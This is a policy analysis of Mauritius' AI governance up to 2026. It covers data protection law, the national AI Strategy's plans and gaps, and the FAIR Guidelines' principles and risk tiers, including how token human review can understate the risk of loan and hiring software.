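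She can complain to the Data Protection Commissioner and, if she disagrees with the outcome, appeal to a tribunal within 21 days. She can also go to the Ombudsperson for Financial Services, who handles consumers' complaints against financial institutions, according to Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2026* (2026). The Data Protection Act does not entitle her to the loan, and it does not clearly entitle her to a second decision by a human. The FAIR Guidelines of April 2026 were the first Mauritian guidance on AI to ask banks to provide that review, but they are not binding, so a bank can still refuse.

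### Amendments up to December 2026

Parliament could remove much of this uncertainty by amending section 38, and the government has said it wants to. *Doing Business In... 2025* (Tegally, Xavier and Luckraz, 2025) describes a plan to align the Data Protection Act fully with international standards, particularly the GDPR and those on automatic processing.

There is no sign that this had happened by December 2026. Parliament amended many laws in August 2025, but not the Data Protection Act or the Cybersecurity and Cybercrime Act. Its anti-money-laundering Act of April 2026 and the Parliament of Mauritius' *Finance Act 2026* (2026) did not amend either one. A companion to the Finance Act covers technology and financial services, but Venture Law's *Mauritius Finance Act 2026 and the Economic and Financial Measures (Miscellaneous Provisions)* (2026) mentions only new cyber-resilience duties, not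 automated decisions, in its overview of the two Acts.

The government made new regulations under the Data Protection Act in 2026. Controllers already had to appoint someone responsible for data protection, but the Act did not specify the person's qualifications or tasks. *The new DPO regulations* (Rambajun, 2026) explains that from 1 January 2027, the data protection officer must be a certified member of staff who reports to the highest level of management. Organisations can't outsource the role, and they will have to involve the officer promptly in all data protection matters. They also can't dismiss or penalise the officer for lawfully doing the job. A bank planning to score loan applicants with new software, for example, would have to involve its officer.

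## 2025 to April 2026: how the new strategy was written and what it plans

The government elected in November 2024 set the goal of a "Hi-Tech Intelligent Island" in its Government Programme of January 2025, and allAfrica reported that a new national AI strategy would be a key component. Officials, business leaders and UNDP spent much of the next fifteen months preparing the strategy. Their plan is much broader than the 2018 one, with proposals for nursery schools, hospitals, ports and the police, but it has no budget or timetable.

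### From the Blueprint to the Strategy

The government unveiled the Digital Transformation Blueprint on 26 May 2025. It has four pillars (infrastructure, skills, the economy and the environment) and five *enablers* that all the pillars depend on: shared digital systems, legal reform, institutional governance, cybersecurity, and data governance and AI. The government describes the Strategy as its way of carrying out the last enabler.

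*A Blueprint For Mauritius*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper Africa, lists three promises on AI: a national strategy, an AI Unit to bring AI into all national digital projects, and a separate National AI Policy to govern ethics. The strategy and the AI Unit now exist. The FAIR Guidelines seem to have taken the place of the National AI Policy, although a policy "to govern" AI sounds more binding than voluntary principles.

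The June 2025 Budget confirmed the AI Unit and added a programme for start-ups that use AI, according to EDB Mauritius' *Budget Measures 2025/26* (2025). About 80 people from ministries, companies, universities and civil society attended a UNDP-supported workshop on carrying out the Blueprint (UNDP, *Supporting Digital Transformation in Mauritius*).

For the Strategy itself, the ministry set up five working groups on governance and ethics, automation and prediction in government, research and innovation, training and awareness, and flagship projects. Kevin Ramkaloan, the head of Business Mauritius, chaired the core team. Putting a business leader in charge made some sense, because companies will have to do much of the adopting. It may also help to explain why the Strategy has a lot about investors and start-ups but little about people whose jobs AI might replace. Ramkaloan writes that civil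 society took part too, but the Strategy has no list of members, so it is hard to tell how much influence civil society had.

UNDP ran its consultations using the AI Landscape Assessment, which helps a country judge how ready it is to adopt AI. It names participants from energy, telecoms, technology, health, finance, education and small business, along with several public bodies. It does not name a trade union, consumer association or human rights organisation, although its launch notice mentions civil society in general terms. Participants wanted more engineers with practical AI skills, safer ways to share data, more computing power and better incentives for start-ups, all of which are in the Strategy. But UNDP does not date the consultations, and the Prime Minister had signed his foreword by mid-February 2026, so the consultations may have done more to confirm the text than to change it.

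### How ready is Mauritius?

In describing the country's starting position, the Strategy cites a score of 0.94 out of 1 in the 2025 GovTech Maturity Index, a World Bank measure of how far governments have digitised their own work. The World Bank's *GovTech Maturity Index 2025* (2025) places Mauritius in Group A, the highest of four groups, with 79 other economies. Group A starts at 0.75 and averages 0.862, so 0.94 would be high even within that group. Only 13% of economies in the Bank's Africa region are in Group A.

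The score is much weaker evidence about AI, though the government cites it in a chapter on AI readiness. Most of the index's 48 indicators concern systems such as tax portals, payroll and procurement, which a ministry can run well without knowing how to check an AI model for bias. For Mauritius, the World Bank relied on the government's own survey answers. The Bank's *Global Program on GovTech & Public Sector Innovation* also warns that the index "is not meant to evaluate an economy's GovTech readiness or performance".

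The government plans to deliver many of its AI services through the Government Online Centre, its main digital gateway. When Avinash Ramtohul became minister in November 2024, he found that the centre had no proper backup site, so a fire could have cut off public services, according to Bizweek's *AI readiness is a precursor to any strategic plan or roadmap*. The government has since set up an external data centre at a Mauritius Telecom site.

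The Strategy's other main piece of evidence is Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, in which Mauritius "ranks among the leading countries in Africa". This is true, but its world rank has been falling. It was 57th in 2022. In 2024 it was 69th, though still first in sub-Saharan Africa, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Mauritius Emerges as a Leading African Digital Transformation Model*. In 2025 it was 71st, behind Kenya (65th) and South Africa (67th), according to Channels TV's *Nigeria Ranked 72nd On 2025 Global Govt AI Readiness Index*. Moyo (2026), in *Egypt tops Africa in AI readiness as strategy turns to action*, puts Egypt first in Africa at 51st.

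These ranks are not fully comparable. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) explain in the index report that earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services, while the new one measures how well it can harness AI to benefit the public. Their January 2026 version, which replaced December's, moved Nigeria from 72nd to 70th, so Mauritius may have moved by a place or two as well. A fall from 69th to 71st means little. Losing first place in the region is more awkward for a government that wants to be the regional leader, but the index came out before the Strategy, and Mauritius may rank higher in the next edition.

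The government also claims "comparatively strong performance" in digital infrastructure. The comparison must be with its neighbours, because no country in sub-Saharan Africa scored above 56 out of 100 on AI infrastructure, while the United States scored 89.27 (iAfrica).

Besides the shortage of AI researchers, companies and specialists, the government admits to two less obvious weaknesses. It has enough data for targeted uses of AI, but the data lacks common standards and doesn't move easily between systems. It has also made little use of the international agreements it has signed, although the new plan depends on many more of them.

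### Shared computers and shared data

The government groups its proposals into six dimensions: digital infrastructure, innovation, AI for all, governance, adoption, and international collaboration. The Strategy also has five "strategic pillars" and six "strategic priorities", which cover much the same topics under other names.

The largest infrastructure proposal is a national computing and cloud service. Universities, small firms and start-ups would share access to GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in modern AI, and some would receive credits to pay for it. A *sovereign cloud*, meaning servers under national control, would handle government work and other sensitive projects.

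The government wants this for "technological independence", but it plans to use foreign or commercial clouds for the work that needs the most power. At the forum covered by Bizweek, Ramtohul said the government was already renting GPUs in Mauritius and abroad while keeping its data in the country. GPUs abroad can't process data that stays in Mauritius, so presumably only less sensitive data leaves. Renting is still a sensible choice for an island with limited electricity. Ramtohul said power reserves were tight. Mauritius planned to add about 400 megawatts over three years, but he said this "doesn't mean we can have 20 data centers tomorrow".

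The government also proposes *sectoral data spaces*, secure collections of data with common rules, for health, finance, tourism, the environment, energy and agriculture. If hospitals stored eye scans in the same format, for example, a university could train a model to detect diabetic eye disease without negotiating with each hospital separately. To protect patients, the government suggests removing names, generating artificial records that resemble real ones, or using *federated learning*, in which each hospital trains the model on its own computers and shares only the results. Removing names may not be enough in a country of 1.2 million people, where a rare disease and a home village could identify someone.

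A separate open data platform would publish government datasets under a Freedom of Information Act. In May 2025 the Blueprint still listed that Act among the laws to be passed.

Finally, the government wants an AI Technology Park, with smaller regional parks linked to it. It would develop the parks with private partners, and they would house laboratories, start-ups and research centres. The Strategy gives no site, size or cost, whereas the 2018 plan for an AI campus specified a number of students.

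### Trials, test centres and a fund

A *regulatory sandbox* lets a company test a new product under a regulator's supervision before it goes on general sale. The government proposes sandboxes for finance, health, farming, tourism and public services, and physical test zones in places such as hospitals, ports and city districts.

The lessons from these trials are meant to inform regulations, certification and government purchasing rules. This is one of the clearest ways in the Strategy that a voluntary principle could become binding. If a trial of credit-scoring software showed that staff caught many errors when they reviewed refusals, a regulator would have local evidence for requiring that review. The Strategy does not explain who could enter a sandbox, how long a trial would last or who would compensate a patient or borrower if it went wrong.

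The government also wants AI Centres of Excellence for health, financial services, agriculture, climate resilience, cybersecurity and the creative industries. They would do research, train specialists and offer expert testing. The testing could be especially valuable because Mauritius buys most of its AI. A hospital that can't judge a foreign vendor's accuracy figures could ask the centre for health to try the product on Mauritian patients' data. But the centres would operate under the ministry that promotes AI, so they would need some freedom to publish unfavourable results.

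The Strategy proposes incubators and a national AI Innovation Fund for start-ups. The fund would help companies build prototypes, turn research into products and sell abroad. The Strategy doesn't set the fund's size or say where the money would come from. Smaller proposals include workshops with robotics kits and 3D printers, including mobile ones for remote areas.

### AI lessons for nine groups

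The most detailed chapter covers AI for All and Inclusion, a programme to teach the whole population about AI. The government treats AI literacy as a basic skill comparable to reading or arithmetic, and divides learners into nine groups:

- pre-primary pupils and their teachers
- primary pupils and their teachers
- secondary pupils and their teachers
- vocational learners and trainers
- university students, lecturers and researchers
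- learners with special educational needs and their teachers
- working adults
- adults who are not working, including carers and retired people
- policymakers and other leaders

The youngest children would learn about AI through play and storytelling. Secondary pupils would debate its ethics and design projects for their school or community, and universities would have compulsory AI modules. Learners with special educational needs would use AI as an assistive tool.

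The courses cover how AI works, how to write good prompts (instructions to an AI system), how to use AI tools, and how to use them ethically. The lessons on prompts may go out of date fastest, because newer models need less careful wording. Material would be available in several languages, online and offline, with radio, print and community sessions for people who rarely use the internet. Learners would earn certificates through quizzes and practical projects.

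This addresses Hendawy and Ansari's complaint that the 2018 strategy neglected the public's skills. The programme would run in three undated phases, starting with a curriculum, pilots and the first trained teachers, then expanding to all districts, and ending with an evaluation.

To fill specialist jobs sooner, the government proposes faster work permits for foreign experts, tax benefits, help with relocation and a Mauritius AI Fellowship.

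### Who has to do what

On governance, the government for now prefers guidance from sector regulators to a single AI Act. The most practical part of the chapter is a table that assigns tasks to institutions and sets how often to review them.

| Area | Who leads | Tasks | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Data Protection Commissioner | Publish templates for data protection impact assessments in each sector, run audits, issue guidance on data breaches | Annual |
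| AI governance | The ministry and a National AI Council | Write purchasing guidelines that include ethics, pilot sandboxes, keep registers of models and datasets | "Bi-annual" |
| Skills and culture | Civil Service College and Higher Education Commission | Train legal, technical and purchasing staff, set norms for disclosure | Annual |
| Cybersecurity | CERT-MU and NCC | Prepare for incidents involving AI, run exercises | Annual |
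| International cooperation | Foreign ministry and the ministry | Align with African Union, OECD and UNESCO principles, negotiate agreements | "Bi-annual" |

CERT-MU is the national computer emergency response team, and the NCC is probably the National Cybersecurity Committee.

The Commissioner's task seems the most likely to have an effect, because the Data Protection Act already lets the Commissioner carry out audits. The purchasing guidelines could matter even more, because ministries buy a lot of software. But responsibility for them falls partly to a National AI Council that the government had not yet set up. The Strategy does not mention the 2018 council or the Emerging Technologies Council, or explain how the new council would avoid their problems.

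The review intervals don't set a deadline for first completing the work, so the ministry could keep to the review schedule without ever writing its purchasing guidelines. "Bi-annual" is also ambiguous, since it can mean twice a year or, in loose usage, every two years.

The table omits some of the most important institutions. The government wants the Bank of Mauritius and the Financial Services Commission to issue guidelines and codes of practice for AI, but the table lists no task or review interval for either. It lists none for the health ministry either, although health care appears in nearly every list of possible uses.

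### Traffic lights, crime patterns and neighbours

The government suggests several uses for AI. Traffic lights would respond to congestion and give buses priority. Software would plan rubbish collection, detect water leaks and help farmers use less water. It would also help doctors diagnose patients and decide which to see first. Residents could ask questions in plain language about the law and, through a virtual assistant called DIVA, about public services. Wearable devices would raise an alarm in cases of domestic violence or when an elderly person is in danger.

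The riskiest proposal is crime pattern analysis, which the government associates with "predictive prevention" and the fight against drug trafficking. It adds in a later chapter that uses of AI in justice and public safety should support human decisions, not automate them. This limit is sensible but wouldn't remove the main danger. If the police record more crime in one neighbourhood because they patrol it more often, the software may recommend still more patrols there, and an officer who approves the recommendation could easily miss the error.

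Abroad, the government wants closer cooperation with the European Union, Singapore and India, and funding from bodies such as the World Bank and the African Development Bank. In its own region it proposes:

- an Indian Ocean network for joint research and pilot projects
- an annual African AI summit in Mauritius
- a sandbox where start-ups could test products in several countries
- common standards and certification, developed with the African Union

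Mauritius could host a summit largely on its own initiative, but the cross-border sandbox would be much harder because regulators in each country would have to agree on what a company may test and who is responsible for any harm. Since the government admits that it has unused agreements, it should perhaps start with one partner and one product.

### No budget and no dates

The Strategy contains no budget, cost estimates or dated delivery plan. The government calls its example projects "indicative and exploratory" and writes that they "do not constitute commitments, mandates or implementation decisions". It leaves open which institution would own each project, how that institution would pay for it and which projects would come first.

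The government could have published a cost range for the computing service, or a date for the first sandbox, without choosing a technology, though it may have wanted to keep its options open. The 2018 plan had the same omission. Iida and colleagues find that governments in many countries now have strategies but often lack dedicated funding.

Some of the missing material may exist elsewhere or still be in preparation. In March 2026 UNDP promised to help with an implementation roadmap and an investment map, which would show where money should go first. L'Express reports that the 2025–26 Budget includes 25 million rupees for public-sector AI, but the government does not connect that sum to any proposal in the Strategy.

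Ramtohul insisted after the launch that the Strategy would not become another dormant policy paper. He said that the government was tracking the Blueprint's 84 projects on a dashboard, would do the same for AI, and would set up an implementation working group. Ministers, senior civil servants and the Prime Minister can see the dashboard, which could put pressure on a slow ministry, but people outside government would need a public version to check the results.

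### Six principles from Research ICT Africa

In 2025 Tshepiso Hadebe and Pria Chetty of Research ICT Africa, a Cape Town research organisation, published a critique of the first strategy. They accepted that its digital ambitions were realistic, but argued that it could deepen inequality unless the government built six principles into it: human rights primacy, democratic governance, economic justice, equity and inclusion, data justice, and sustainability. In particular, they called for enforced human rights impact assessments, support for women and disabled people in skills training, and standard ways to measure AI's environmental footprint. The new Strategy meets some of these demands.

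The strategy does best on equity and inclusion. Its training programme includes gender-responsive content, accessible design for disabled people, and outreach to rural areas. But there are no targets, so the government could train far more men than women without missing any goal.

The government refers repeatedly to constitutional rights and privacy, but it doesn't provide for human rights impact assessments. The closest it comes is having the Commissioner publish templates for data protection impact assessments, which are narrower. Crime software that used only neighbourhood totals might not need a data protection assessment, even though it could lead to unfair policing of everyone in a neighbourhood. A human rights assessment would cover that harm, as well as whether the police should use the software at all.

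The Strategy is mixed on democratic governance. One of its ethical principles calls for complaint mechanisms and public involvement in design and oversight, and the working groups included people from outside government. But the National Assembly has no role in overseeing the plan, and the Strategy includes no commitment to publish regular progress reports.

The Strategy is weaker still on economic justice. It would give small firms computing credits and workers retraining. In his foreword, Ramtohul asks who benefits from automation and "who risks exclusion", but the Strategy doesn't estimate how many jobs are at risk and offers no support for people whom retraining doesn't help.

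On data justice, the President writes in his foreword that data must "empower citizens, not expose them". But the government also describes a Citizen Data Hub, a central source of information on the whole population that all public services would consult. Much of the data sharing through the hub could fall under the Data Protection Act's need-to-know exemption. The Strategy proposes good data management and privacy technology, but no new right for residents to see which departments have looked at their records.

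Sustainability may be the clearest gap. The government wants efficient data centres that run on renewable energy, but it doesn't propose to measure the electricity and water AI uses or the emissions it causes. The Strategy draws its nine ethical principles partly from the Financial Services Commission's list, but leaves out that list's principle of environmental sustainability. Measurement would matter most for the plan to use cloud services abroad. Moving the heaviest computing to another country would reduce electricity use in Mauritius, and without figures for the foreign data centres, the government could mistake this for a reduction in AI's total footprint.

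## April 2026: the FAIR principles, their scope and the four levels of risk

The government leaves most of the ethical detail to the 36-page FAIR Guidelines. The Ministry of Information Technology, Communication and Innovation uses them to explain its four pillars, set out which uses of AI the guidelines cover and offer a method for judging risk. The method works well for easy cases, such as a spelling checker. It is much less reliable for software that scores borrowers or sorts job applicants, because the ministry lists each as an example of both medium and high risk.

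### What the four pillars ask of a hospital

The ministry wants the pillars to "guide real decisions". For example, a hospital might buy software that uses patients' symptoms to suggest who should see a doctor first.

Under *fairness*, the hospital should consider how the software's data and suggestions affect different groups of patients. Software trained on records from another country may underestimate how common diabetes is in Mauritius. The ministry also mentions "legitimate expectations", an administrative law term for what people can reasonably expect from a public body. If the hospital has always promised to treat the most urgent cases first, patients can expect the software to follow the same rule.

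Under *accountability*, the hospital should know who answers for the software's mistakes, and doctors should keep using their own judgement in important cases. The ministry includes transparency under this principle, so the hospital should also be able to explain how the software reaches its suggestions, with more detail when the risk is greater.

*Inclusiveness* is the hardest idea to apply to a single hospital, because the ministry writes mostly about spreading AI's benefits across the economy. A small clinic could use it to argue for training or shared tools. *Integrity* is more concrete and means that the hospital should use patients' records lawfully, protect the software from attackers and make sure it can cope when something goes wrong.

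*Responsibility* covers what happens after installation, including slow and cumulative effects, which the ministry considers especially important in essential services. For example, junior doctors who always follow the software's ranking of patients may never learn to sort them themselves, and a test at the time of purchase would not reveal this.

The ministry lists safety as a consideration that informs all four pillars without creating separate obligations, rather than as a pillar of its own. It treats transparency, security, non-discrimination, redress and *contestability* (people's ability to challenge a decision) the same way.

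### When the pillars conflict

The ministry expects the pillars to conflict sometimes, and it doesn't rank them. Organisations should weigh them together and settle conflicts by looking at proportionality, the public interest and the context. Proportionality means that a measure should be no more burdensome than its purpose justifies.

Fairness and integrity would conflict if a bank wanted to test its loan software for ethnic bias. Kwet Ng told Sivaramen that software trained on past lending could shut out poorer, rural and Creole applicants (Mauritian Creoles are mostly of African descent). To check for this, the bank needs to know applicants' ethnicity. Fairness is a reason to collect that information, but integrity includes data protection, which is a reason not to. The bank can't easily use official figures instead, because the national census last asked about ethnic community in 1972.

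The three criteria help a little. To keep the test proportionate, the bank could ask a sample of volunteers and use their answers only for the test. The public has an interest in knowing whether banks discriminate, and the context matters because a mortgage affects a family more than a small overdraft does. But another bank could apply the same criteria and reasonably decide not to collect the data, and the ministry names no one to decide which bank is right.

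Existing law limits this balancing. The bank could not break the Data Protection Act for the sake of fairness, so it would have to meet the Act's conditions for using data on ethnic origin before it did any balancing.

### The Strategy's nine principles

The Strategy adopts nine ethical principles, drawing on the Financial Services Commission's list and the Higher Education Commission's guidelines for universities. Inclusivity, for example, is on the universities' list but not the financial one. Most of the nine have some counterpart in the FAIR Guidelines, but the details differ.

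| Principle in the Strategy | What it asks for | Closest match in the Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Legality and purpose limitation | Lawful, specific and proportionate purposes | Integrity |
| Transparency and explainability | Disclosure of AI use, "model cards" describing each model, an explanation of its logic | Accountability, with more explanation where the risk is greater |
| Human oversight and accountability | Human control and named responsibility | Accountability |
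| Fairness and non-discrimination | Bias checks and representative data | Fairness |
| Privacy and data minimisation | Collecting only necessary data, removing or replacing names | Integrity |
| Security and resilience | Protection against attack and manipulation | Integrity |
| Auditability and traceability | Logs of training data, model versions, prompts and outputs | Accountability and responsibility, with records "as relevant" |
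| Inclusivity and accessibility | Systems that suit users' languages, cultures and disabilities | Inclusiveness, which is more about who gets access to AI |
| Public engagement and redress | Complaint mechanisms, a public role in design and oversight | Accountability for redress, with no direct match for a public role in design |

The nine principles are stricter and more specific. If they were applied literally, a shop that used a chatbot to draft advertisements would have to log every prompt, as well as training data it had never seen. The government presumably doesn't expect this, since it calls its overall approach "risk-proportionate", but it doesn't explain which principles a low-risk user can skip. The Guidelines are more realistic for small organisations because the ministry adjusts its expectations to the risk.

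The Strategy's nine principles would be easier to enforce, however. An inspector can check whether a log exists, but would find it much harder to judge whether a company used the "informed judgement" that the ministry asks for under fairness. A regulator that wanted to turn one of the two lists into rules might therefore prefer the Strategy's.

The Strategy's list has no real equivalent of the responsibility pillar. The Financial Services Commission had included continuous monitoring among its principles, but the government did not make it a separate principle. An organisation that followed only the nine principles could keep excellent logs and never consider whether to withdraw the system.

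### Who should do what

The ministry describes AI governance as a shared task and gives each group a role:

- *Government and public institutions* set the direction, coordinate across ministries, train their staff, and build the FAIR principles into purchasing, decisions and services.
- *Regulators* interpret the Guidelines for their own sectors, identify sensitive uses of AI, add AI to their existing inspections and coordinate with one another.
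- *Companies* design and use AI in line with the pillars, manage the risks, keep documentation and cooperate with regulators. This applies to firms of every size, although the ministry expects less from small ones.
- *Universities and research institutions* study the effects of AI, teach skills and provide independent evidence.
- *Civil society and individuals* give feedback on how AI affects society, raise awareness and represent affected communities.

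Regulators have the most important role because they already have legal powers, but the ministry can't order them to use those powers. The ministry expects later policies and laws to set detailed duties and provide for enforcement.

Civil society has the opposite problem, with a task but few means of doing it. A consumer association can't comment on a bank's loan software if it doesn't know the bank uses any. The ministry asks organisations to be open about their use of AI but doesn't give the public access to risk assessments. The Strategy's proposed registers of models and datasets would help if the government published them.

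### A wide scope with four exclusions

The Guidelines apply in every sector to AI systems that organisations develop in Mauritius or obtain from abroad. They also apply when an organisation uses AI elsewhere in a way that affects people, organisations or public interests in Mauritius. For example, they would cover a French company that screened Mauritian job applicants from an office in Paris. The Data Protection Act applies to far fewer foreign companies. Compliance with the Guidelines is voluntary, so their wide scope places little burden on the ministry.

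The ministry does not define artificial intelligence. A chatbot clearly counts, but a lender that scores applicants with a spreadsheet formula could argue that it isn't using AI. A wrong refusal would still hurt the applicant as much as one from an AI system.

The Guidelines do not apply to AI used for military, defence, national security or counter-terrorism purposes. The ministry writes that separate legal, constitutional and security frameworks govern those uses, but it does not name any. Such exclusions are common, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar one for military, defence and national security purposes.

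### Is crime analysis a matter of national security?

The ministry does not exclude ordinary policing, so the Guidelines should cover most police uses of AI. It is less clear whether they cover the crime pattern analysis proposed in the Strategy. The government wants it to strengthen "national safety" through predictions about "drug trafficking and emerging threats". Software that helps the police find drug traffickers would normally be within the Guidelines, but "emerging threats" could mean anything from a new synthetic drug to a terrorist group.

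Knowing who uses the software would not settle the matter, because the same police force investigates burglaries and protects national security. Mauritius has no army, and the police include the coast guard and a paramilitary unit called the Special Mobile Force.

The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, and one system can have two. If the police bought software to find drug smugglers and later also used it to look for terrorists, the Guidelines would presumably still cover the work on smuggling. The ministry doesn't explain how to treat a mixed system or who decides what its purpose is. In practice the police would probably decide, and they would have some reason to choose the purpose that came with fewer expectations.

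A tool labelled as national security would still face some limits. The Strategy says that tools for public safety should be transparent, proportionate and "subject to strict human oversight", and it makes no exception there for national security. But the Strategy is voluntary too. The Data Protection Act is binding, but the Prime Minister can exempt personal data from any of its provisions if he considers this necessary for national security, defence or public security.

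"Public security" is arguably broader than any of the purposes the ministry excludes. A system for tracking drug gangs could therefore be exempt from the Act but still fall within the Guidelines, leaving voluntary guidance to cover some of the country's most sensitive personal data.

### Five factors and four tiers

When organisations and regulators assess a system's risk, the ministry asks them to consider five factors:

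- *impact*: whether the system influences people's rights, opportunities, access to services or major life outcomes
- *autonomy*: how much the system decides by itself, and whether a person can override it
- *scale*: how many people it affects and how often
- *reversibility*: how easily someone can correct a mistake
- *data sensitivity*: whether it uses personal, financial, health or other sensitive data

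No single factor decides a system's risk level. The ministry doesn't assign weights or scores but relies on professional judgement about the overall effect. This leaves room for differences in context, but it also means two careful people can put the same system at different levels.

| Tier | Examples | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low: errors are usually minor and easy to correct | Sorting email, checking grammar, translating, summarising, planning tasks | Basic documentation, openness about the use of AI, routine supervision |
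| Medium: the system influences decisions, but people stay involved and can usually correct the outcome | Screening job applications, helping with customer service cases, prioritising inspections, supporting loan decisions that a person makes | Clear responsibility, a written risk assessment, testing before use, defined oversight |
| High: errors, bias or misuse could cause significant harm, unfair treatment or loss of rights | Eligibility for benefits or housing, access to education or jobs, credit and insurance, medical diagnosis, enforcement | Formal approval, closer scrutiny, thorough documentation, stronger human oversight, continuous monitoring, a plan for stepping in |
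| Unacceptable: AI may be inappropriate whatever the benefits | Mass surveillance, manipulation, intentional discrimination, irreversible decisions without meaningful human involvement, dangerous uses without adequate safeguards | None, because the ministry leaves these uses to the law |

Several activities appear in two tiers. Scheduling is both low-risk and medium-risk, which makes sense if one tool books meeting rooms and the other allocates hospital appointments. The difference is less obvious for inspection work, which is both medium-risk and high-risk. Software that ranks restaurants in the order food inspectors should visit them helps to "prioritise" inspections (medium), but it is also "used in" inspection (high).

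Crime pattern analysis has the same problem. Police could call it a tool for prioritising cases, but the high-risk tier seems to fit better because enforcement can lead to searches and arrests. If the software relied on continuous camera surveillance, it might belong in the unacceptable tier. Ng told Sivaramen that surveillance systems with facial recognition were already operating in Mauritius without a comprehensive legal framework.

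### Six reasons to look again

The ministry also lists six *escalation triggers*, signs that a system may need more attention than it is getting:

- AI plays a part in decisions about rights, eligibility or access to essential services.
- The system has become more autonomous, with limited human oversight.
- The organisation uses it on a large scale.
- It uses sensitive or high-risk data.
- Its purpose, scope or performance has changed materially.
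- There is credible evidence of harm, bias or misuse.

One trigger is enough. Escalation means closer attention, and the organisation does not necessarily have to stop using the system.

Four of the five risk factors have a matching trigger, but reversibility oddly has none, even though the risk of an irreversible mistake is a strong reason for review. The triggers for material changes and evidence of harm are the most useful additions, since they can catch a system that seemed harmless when the organisation first classified it.

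DIVA, the virtual assistant that the government wants in every mobile public service, would meet the trigger for scale from the start, even if it only gave out opening hours. If it later told people whether they qualified for a benefit, it would also meet the triggers for eligibility and change of purpose. The Mauritius AI Unit's demonstration chatbot, a prototype of DIVA limited to three policy documents, seems low-risk. But the government is buying the official system separately, so a low rating for the prototype would be little evidence of the official system's risks.

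The ministry doesn't explain who should receive an escalated case. A bank might send it to its board, but a firm with five employees may have nobody above the person who chose the software.

The controls have a similar gap. They should match a level of risk "to be defined by a competent authority", which the ministry does not name. Elsewhere it expects organisations to assess risk themselves, so they can presumably use their own classifications until an authority is named, but the ministry doesn't confirm this.

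Sector regulators are the obvious candidates to classify AI systems by risk. The Financial Services Commission could do this fairly easily for insurers. It is less clear who would do it for a hotel that uses AI to hire waiters, because no sector regulator supervises recruitment across the whole economy. The planned National AI Council might classify such systems.

### A loan decision with a clerk attached

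The ministry's medium-risk examples include AI that supports credit and loan assessments "where final decisions are made by humans". Its high-risk examples include AI used in "credit assessment, insurance or other financial decision-making", with no mention of who decides. Software that recommends loan decisions to a bank clerk, who makes the final decision, fits both descriptions.

This gives the bank an easy way to lower the tier. Suppose its software rejects loan applications automatically, which is clearly high-risk. The bank then hires a clerk to confirm each rejection with a click and reclassifies the software as medium-risk. It still has to test the software and write a risk assessment, but the ministry mentions formal approval only for higher-risk systems. If the clerk confirms every rejection, applicants get the same refusals while the system receives less scrutiny.

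The five risk factors suggest a different result. Adding a clerk changes only the software's autonomy, and doesn't change even that in practice if the clerk never disagrees with the software. The loan matters just as much to the applicant, the bank handles the same number of applications and uses the same financial data, and a wrong refusal is just as hard to reverse. Since no single factor is decisive, the most sensible reading is that software for important loans usually stays high-risk, with or without a clerk.

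The escalation triggers support this reading, because AI still plays a part in an eligibility decision. However, the ministry doesn't say that a trigger moves a system into a higher tier.

The ministry also says oversight that "exists only in form", with nobody able to step in, does not meet the Guidelines' purpose. The people in charge of oversight need authority, competence and enough information to intervene. A clerk who sees only a score, or who would get into trouble for overruling it, can't oversee the software in this way. The software is still making the decision, so the bank should not call it medium-risk.

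The ministry doesn't provide a way to tell a real check from a token one. It sets no minimum time for each case and no expected rate of disagreement. A rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because if the clerk overrules two scores in a thousand, the clerk may be careless or the software may be very accurate. The bank could find out which by slipping in some files with known errors and counting how many the clerk caught.

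In Mauritius Times' *Mauritius Needs an Ai Decision-Rights Map Before it Scales* (2026), the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky proposes a finer division. Organisations would sort their tasks into four groups:

- AI acts, with routine monitoring.
- AI recommends and a person approves.
- Someone independently verifies the AI's output before anyone acts on it.
- A person makes the decision.

Tsipursky writes that for financial and hiring decisions, the reviewer may have to compare the output with independent records. His scheme distinguishes a clerk who checks the applicant's payslips from one who just clicks "confirm", whereas in the ministry's example both would count as humans who make the final decision. The distinction is useful, but Tsipursky offers no evidence that his scheme reduces errors, and he has an interest in selling such schemes because he runs a consultancy and has written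 a book on AI adoption.

For now, a bank has little to gain from this trick because it can ignore the Guidelines. The weakness would matter much more if the Bank of Mauritius copied the tiers into its rules, since a lower tier would then save banks money. The central bank would do better to require a high-risk assessment for all consumer lending, with exceptions for banks that could show their human checks worked.

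### The 280 applications nobody reads

The medium-risk and high-risk levels appear to overlap for recruitment. Tools that "support the shortlisting or screening of job applications" are medium-risk, while systems that "affect access to education, employment or professional opportunities" are high-risk. A shortlisting tool would almost certainly affect access to employment, so it could fit both descriptions.

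Suppose a hotel receives 300 applications for one job. Software ranks them, and a manager reads the top 20 and hires one person. Nobody reads the other 280 applications, so the software makes the final decision on them, and however careful the manager is, it doesn't help those applicants. The hotel can still say that human judgement remains involved, because the manager made the final decision about who got the job.

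This case is realistic, since Ng expects AI tools to filter job applications "before any human reads them". The 280 applicants might be able to rely on section 38 of the Data Protection Act, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but they would first have to find out that software had rejected them.

A more modest tool might point out missing certificates while the manager reads all 300 applications. Medium risk seems right for that tool, because the manager has a good chance of noticing a mistake. The ministry's word "support" covers both tools. A better test would be whether a person properly reviews the applicants who lose out, since a biased system would harm them.

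The European Union's AI Act is stricter on both credit and recruitment. With a few exceptions, it classifies software that filters job applications or assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and the general exceptions don't apply to software that profiles individuals. A company can't avoid this classification just by adding a human to the process. This approach places heavy requirements on some fairly harmless tools, which the Mauritian ministry wanted to avoid for small firms.

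### An unacceptable tier without prohibitions

The Guidelines do not prohibit any uses of AI, even those in the unacceptable tier. The ministry writes that they "do not define or prohibit such uses", and a later passage headed "Prohibited and Restricted Uses" contains no prohibitions.

This restraint is reasonable because banning a technology is a serious step, and the ministry wants any ban to rest on evidence and go through democratic and legal processes. That could happen fairly soon. According to allAfrica's *Ile Maurice* (2026), the government was consulting the Attorney General in July about an AI law for the following year, based on the FAIR principles.

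But even without a law, the government could have promised in April that no ministry would use AI for indiscriminate mass surveillance. The ministry expects public institutions to "lead by example", and such a promise would have been an easy way to start. It would also have reassured people worried about facial recognition or crime prediction.

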